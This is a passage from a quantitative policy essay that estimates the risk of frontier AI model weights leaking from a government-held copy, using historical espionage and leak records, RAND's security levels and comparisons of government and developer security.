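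Other errors push the estimate up. The index can link a cover name to a real person only when that person's identity is known. If one source appears under different cover names in the two records and nobody notices, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too high. Early arrests also reduce the overlap, because a spy caught in 1940 would not send reports that appear in the cables of 1944. It is hard to say whether the result is a lower or an upper bound without knowing which errors are larger.

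For model weights, there isn't yet even one list of confirmed thefts from frontier developers, let alone two.

### Could a thief use stolen weights for years unnoticed?

A foreign intelligence service could probably use stolen weights for their whole useful life without being noticed. When Ames and Hanssen betrayed human sources, the Soviets arrested or executed many of them, and those losses prompted the search for a spy. Stealing weights would cause no such visible loss. The agency's own copy would still work, and the thief could run the stolen copy inside a closed building without contacting the insider again.

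The agency is most likely to discover the theft early from its own records, such as a log of an unusually large transfer, but these are of little use if nobody checks them. The FBI's computer system could record searches, but the bureau did not review those records without a specific allegation, so it missed Hanssen repeatedly searching for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

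If a theft went unnoticed at first, its discovery would depend mainly on what the thief did with the model. If a company offered the stolen model to the public, the developer might recognise its answers or find a watermark. An intelligence service that used the model only for its own analysis would give outsiders much less to examine. It could also train another model on the stolen model's answers and then delete the original file, and the new model might look like the result of ordinary distillation. A defector or an intercepted message could still reveal the theft, but that might take many years.

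The agency may therefore either notice a theft of weights within days or weeks or fail to notice it while the model is still valuable. The share of thefts discovered would then depend much more on the agency's monitoring than on how long Cold War spies went undetected. Each known theft would represent two quiet thefts if monitoring revealed half of them and the rest stayed hidden, or ten if it revealed one in ten.

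## Comparing the records and working out a range

Applied to the standard example, the records give anything from 0.025 to 63 percent before any correction for undiscovered thefts:

| Record | Events | Exposure | Rate | Chance before correction | Chance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with clearances | 27 cases | 109 million person-years | 0.25 per million person-years | 0.025% | 0.09% |
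| Administrators, low guess of their number | 2 leaks | 520,000 person-years | 3.8 per million person-years | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Agency networks | 12 break-ins | 425 agency-years | 0.028 per agency-year | 13% | 39% |
| Frontier developers' weights | No known thefts | 15 developer-years | 0.033 per developer-year (Jeffreys) | 13% | 59% |
| Hacking tools, narrow count | 2 losses | 50 agency-years | 0.04 per agency-year | 18% | 36% |
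| Manhattan Project's top staff | 4 spies | 1,000 people | 0.4% of people | 55% | 80% |
| Hacking tools, broad count | 4 losses | 20 agency-years | 0.2 per agency-year | 63% | 89% |

The last column assumes that half of quiet thefts are never discovered and that the rest take ten years on average to be discovered. For most of the records, this multiplies the number of quiet thefts by about 3.5. The multiplier for the Manhattan Project is 2, because after eighty years most of the thefts that will ever be discovered already have been. Public leaks still count once, so the narrow count of hacking tools (Schulte's public leak and Pho's quiet loss) rises from 2 to 4.5.

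The administrators' row doesn't change, because both of its leaks were public and there are no known quiet thefts to multiply. In the developers' row, the correction reduces the 15 developer-years to about one, so the 59 percent comes almost entirely from the Jeffreys prior.

The table omits the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because nobody has counted the models that developers shared without a leak, so we can't calculate a usable rate. It also omits Venado because it has held o3 for less than two years.

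### How much of the gap comes from the choice of record

Percentages can't go above 100, so expected leaks are better for measuring the gap. The standard example would have 1 expected leak at the highest rate in the table and 0.00025 at the lowest, a ratio of about 4,000. That ratio can be split into three parts:

- Counting two losses of hacking tools at five agencies, instead of four at two agencies, divides the expected leaks by 5.
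- Measuring exposure in people instead of agencies divides them by another 10, if 2,000 people at each agency could reach the tools.
- The remaining factor of 80 is the difference between people who guard hacking tools and cleared people in general.

Only the factor of 5 comes from disagreement about the data. The other two factors come from deciding what a government-held copy resembles and whether its risk grows with the number of staff or the number of agencies. The 2,000 is a guess, so the split between those two factors is rough.

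Chance variation matters much less. The top of the 90 percent range is only about twice the bottom for the rate based on 27 clearance cases, and about ten times the bottom for the rate based on two losses of hacking tools. Finding ten more spies among cleared people would raise the lowest figure in the table from 0.025 to 0.034 percent, so better data of the same kind would hardly narrow the gap.

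### Scoring the records

One way to choose between the records is to score how closely each resembles a weights file on an isolated classified machine. In the next table, 2 means a close match, 1 a partial match and 0 little or no match.

| Record | Value to a foreign state | Ease of copying | File size | People with file access | Network isolation | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
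| Manhattan Project | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| People with clearances | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Administrators | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Hacking tools | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Agency networks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Hacking tools score highest because foreign services want them and agencies keep them on restricted networks. They get only 1 for size, since the CIA's largest folder apparently wasn't taken. Every record gets 1 for monitoring, mostly because nobody knows how closely an agency would monitor its weights. The CIA's development network had almost no monitoring.

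Frontier developers would score 8, losing points mainly for their internet connections. The table omits them because their record amounts to one developer-year, which is too little evidence to count for much, however similar the record is.

Three of these records also count something other than a complete file reaching an outsider, so their corrected figures need converting. The conversion uses three guesses: that a quarter of compromised people would get the file out, that half of the thefts of hacking tools would have succeeded with a two-terabyte file, and that one in ten network intruders could reach an isolated machine. The converted figures are 33 percent for the Manhattan Project, 20 percent for hacking tools (on the narrow count) and 4.8 percent for agency networks.

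### A weighted average

The first set of weights below is each score divided by the total of 25. The second gives more weight to secrets that a foreign state would make a special effort to get. The third gives four-fifths of the weight to the two records of cleared people, because those records start from a whole population and not from organisations known for their losses.

| Record | Chance of a leak | Weight by similarity | Weight favouring foreign targets | Weight favouring whole populations |
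|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 33% | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| People with clearances | 0.09% | 8% | 5% | 40% |
| Administrators | 0.4% | 24% | 5% | 40% |
| Hacking tools | 20% | 36% | 60% | 10% |
| Agency networks | 4.8% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| **Weighted average** | | **13%** | **19%** | **4%** |

The 13 percent figure illustrates the method and shouldn't be quoted as a forecast. The Manhattan Project and hacking tools account for 12.5 of its 13.4 percentage points, so the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to those two records. Someone who thinks neither resembles a modern classified computer should expect a figure well below 5 percent.

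The guesses behind the figures matter about as much as the weights given to the records. If a tenth of compromised people could get the file out, instead of a quarter, the 13 percent estimate would fall to 10 percent. If half could, it would rise to 17 percent. The estimate would be 7 percent with no correction for undiscovered thefts, and 22 percent if three-quarters of quiet thefts stayed hidden forever. Adding the frontier developers, with their score of 8, would raise it to 24 percent using their corrected figure but leave it at 13 percent using the uncorrected one.

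A range of roughly 4 to 24 percent covers all of these variations. It is too narrow to be a confidence interval, because each variation changes only one assumption and several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction.

### Changing the time, the people and the sites

Some agencies will hold a copy for longer than the standard example, or give more people access to it. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 13 percent. The middle column assumes the entire risk grows in proportion to that input. The last column recalculates each record in its own unit, so the Manhattan Project's share depends only on the number of people, and the rate for hacking tools depends only on the number of years.

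| Change to the standard example | If all the risk grows in proportion | With each record in its own unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| One year | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Ten years | 25% | 20% |
| 20 people | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 people | 76% | 25% |
| One site | 6.9% | 13% |
| Ten sites | 51% | 13% |

For a copy held for 30 days, the lower figure, 0.2 percent, is probably closer to the truth. Nearly all of the 5.4 percent comes from the Manhattan Project's share, which treats a compromised administrator as equally dangerous over a month and over five years, even though that person would still need an opportunity to copy the file. But the lower figure leaves out the risk of a leak while the copy is being delivered or erased, and that risk could easily be larger than 0.2 percent.

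The number of people with file access is harder to judge. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. In the table, cutting access from 200 people to 20 removes between a third and nine-tenths of the risk, depending on whether outside attacks on the agency or insiders are the main danger.

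Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, considers insiders a much greater risk than these figures imply. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo doubted that the head of any AI company has 50 employees they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that at least one would leak the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

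Nevo's arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the 2 percent rate per person. The converted Manhattan Project figure is 0.2 percent per person, which would put the chance of a leak among the same 50 people at 9.5 percent. At 2 percent, a leak from the standard example's 200 people would be about 98 percent likely, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely people in comparable jobs are known to have taken everything. The 2 percent figure makes more sense as a warning about how much trust a long access list requires than as a measured rate.

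### Why ten sites are not ten times as risky

The last column doesn't change with the number of sites because none of the five records counts exposure by site. The 51 percent for ten sites overstates the effect of adding sites, since it assumes that sites fail independently.

Sites often share software, and a single flaw in it can expose all of them. Rodriguez and Harris's interview describes how the SolarWinds attackers put a backdoor in the networks of 18,000 organisations through one company's updates, then chose more than 200 to exploit. If ten sites had installed that update, an eleventh would have made little difference to whether the attackers got in somewhere. Similarly, if the same 200 people administer every site, opening another adds no potential insiders.

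If half of the 0.072 expected leaks at one site come from causes that all the sites share, then 0.036 are shared and 0.036 are local. Ten sites then have 0.036 + 10 × 0.036 = 0.396 expected leaks, which gives a 33 percent chance of at least one, compared with 51 percent if the sites share no causes.

Every site holds the same file, so a thief needs to get into only one of the ten, and the worst-protected site therefore matters most. RAND makes the same point about extra copies, noting that a thief can take a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

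### When the copy stops mattering

RAND also notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Securing them also loses most of its value once a comparable model is public, which now happens quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

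The copy of o3 at Los Alamos shows how short the period can be. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, o3 scores 147. Kimi K2.5, a downloadable Chinese model, scores 148 and was released on 27 January 2026, about eight months after the o3 weights arrived at Los Alamos. A downloadable model from Alibaba had already reached 146 in July 2025 and, given the uncertainty in these scores, may have been as good as o3.

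The gap in hacking ability may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the gap is six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If a copy is worth stealing for only six months, the illustrative 13 percent risk falls to 1.4 percent. But an agency that replaces its model every six months always has a copy worth stealing, so its risk over five years is still 13 percent. Each leak would then do less harm, though. AISI, as the institute is known, describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. A leak on the first day would take away all of that time, while a leak in the fifth month would take away only a few weeks.

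The period ends when comparable weights become public, which can be well after the developer releases something better. Nevo accepts that a stolen model becomes less valuable in a race between countries once it is overtaken, but not less valuable to someone who wants to do something terrible with it. An agency that trained its copy further on classified data would also have to protect it for longer, since no public model would contain the same secrets.

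### Total risk and added risk

The developer keeps its own copy, so the weights could leak even if the government never received them. If the developer's copy has a 20 percent chance of leaking and the government's has an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24 percent. The government's copy adds 4 percentage points rather than 5 because both copies would leak in 1 percent of cases.

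The added risk is the government copy's chance of leaking multiplied by the chance that the developer's copy doesn't leak. With the illustrative 13 percent, a government copy adds about 10 points if the developer's copy has a 20 percent chance of leaking. If the developer's chance is 90 percent, which is one way to read the "strong consensus" in Dean's poll, the government copy adds only 1.3 points. The added risk is therefore small when the developer's security is poor, but that is a poor reason to approve a government copy.

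The two risks are unlikely to be independent. A foreign service that steals the developer's copy has less reason to attack the government's, while one that fails to steal it may try the government next. In the example with 20 and 5 percent, the added risk could be anywhere from zero, if the government's copy leaks only when the developer's does, to 5 percentage points, if it leaks only when the developer's doesn't.

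Counting only whether the model ever leaks also leaves out some of the harm. If one country has secretly obtained the developer's copy and an administrator later publishes the government's copy, the second leak gives the model to everyone else. A leak from the government could also come years earlier than one from the developer.

### Starting from attackers instead of records

RAND's study took a different approach. Instead of counting past thefts, it sorted attackers into five categories by their resources, listed 38 ways of obtaining weights, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. It then defined five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Dean lists a budget for each:

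| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

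The advantage of this approach is that it can cover attacks nobody has yet detected. RAND warns that estimates based on detected operations systematically understate advanced attacks. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That supports a larger correction for undiscovered thefts, such as the one that raised the weighted average to 22 percent.

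The weakness of RAND's method is that a security level doesn't measure how often anyone will attack. If a defence stops 95 percent of attempts, as Dean's version of the scale requires, the illustrative 13 percent would fit about three serious, independent attempts in five years. It would fit equally well if the defence stopped half of all attempts and there were about a one in four chance that anyone tried. The historical records don't show which situation applies, but they do reflect how often attackers tried.

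Experts also disagreed most about the levels that matter here. Some told RAND that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Averaging these opinions gives a score but doesn't settle who is right, and the weighted average of the historical records has a similar problem.

### Do governments keep secrets better than companies?

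RAND's level 5 looks a lot like a classified facility. It calls for storing weights on a completely isolated network and protecting them to the same standard as Top Secret compartmented information. An agency can do this more easily than a company that has to serve customers over the internet. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3 in May 2025.

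Thiergart also explains why developers can't simply copy government methods. Clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and strict compartments would slow research too much. An agency that only runs a finished model has fewer of these problems because its administrators already have clearances and don't need to experiment with the weights.

The evidence on the other side is mostly historical. The CIA and the NSA lost some of their most valuable files from restricted networks, while no frontier developer is known to have lost its weights, though the developers' record is short. The CIA had certified its development network even though users shared administrator passwords and nobody monitored their activity. A classified network can therefore fall far short of level 5, which requires supervised access for everyone and eight independent layers of security.

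Two other studies that seem to favour governments address slightly different questions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) concludes that government-enforced standards would set the highest security bar for developers, and self-regulation the lowest. This finding is about governments as regulators. A government can write good rules and fail to follow them, as happened at the Office of Personnel Management, whose leaders ignored their own inspector general.

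Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading Western AI projects into one with close ties to the US government. It finds the overall effect on theft unclear, because the merged project would have access to the best government security and leave fewer systems to attack, but might also provoke more serious attacks. A government-held copy would instead add a system to attack, since the developer's own systems would all remain.

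An isolated government machine is probably harder for a remote intruder to reach than a developer's servers. It is much less clear that the government is better at stopping its own staff, who carried out most of the known thefts of hacking tools. Even if the government's copy were ten times safer than the developer's, it would still add some risk. The government's better security could reduce the total risk only if the agency also helped protect the developer's copy, for example through the government penetration testing and staff vetting that Mitch and colleagues suggest opening to AI companies.
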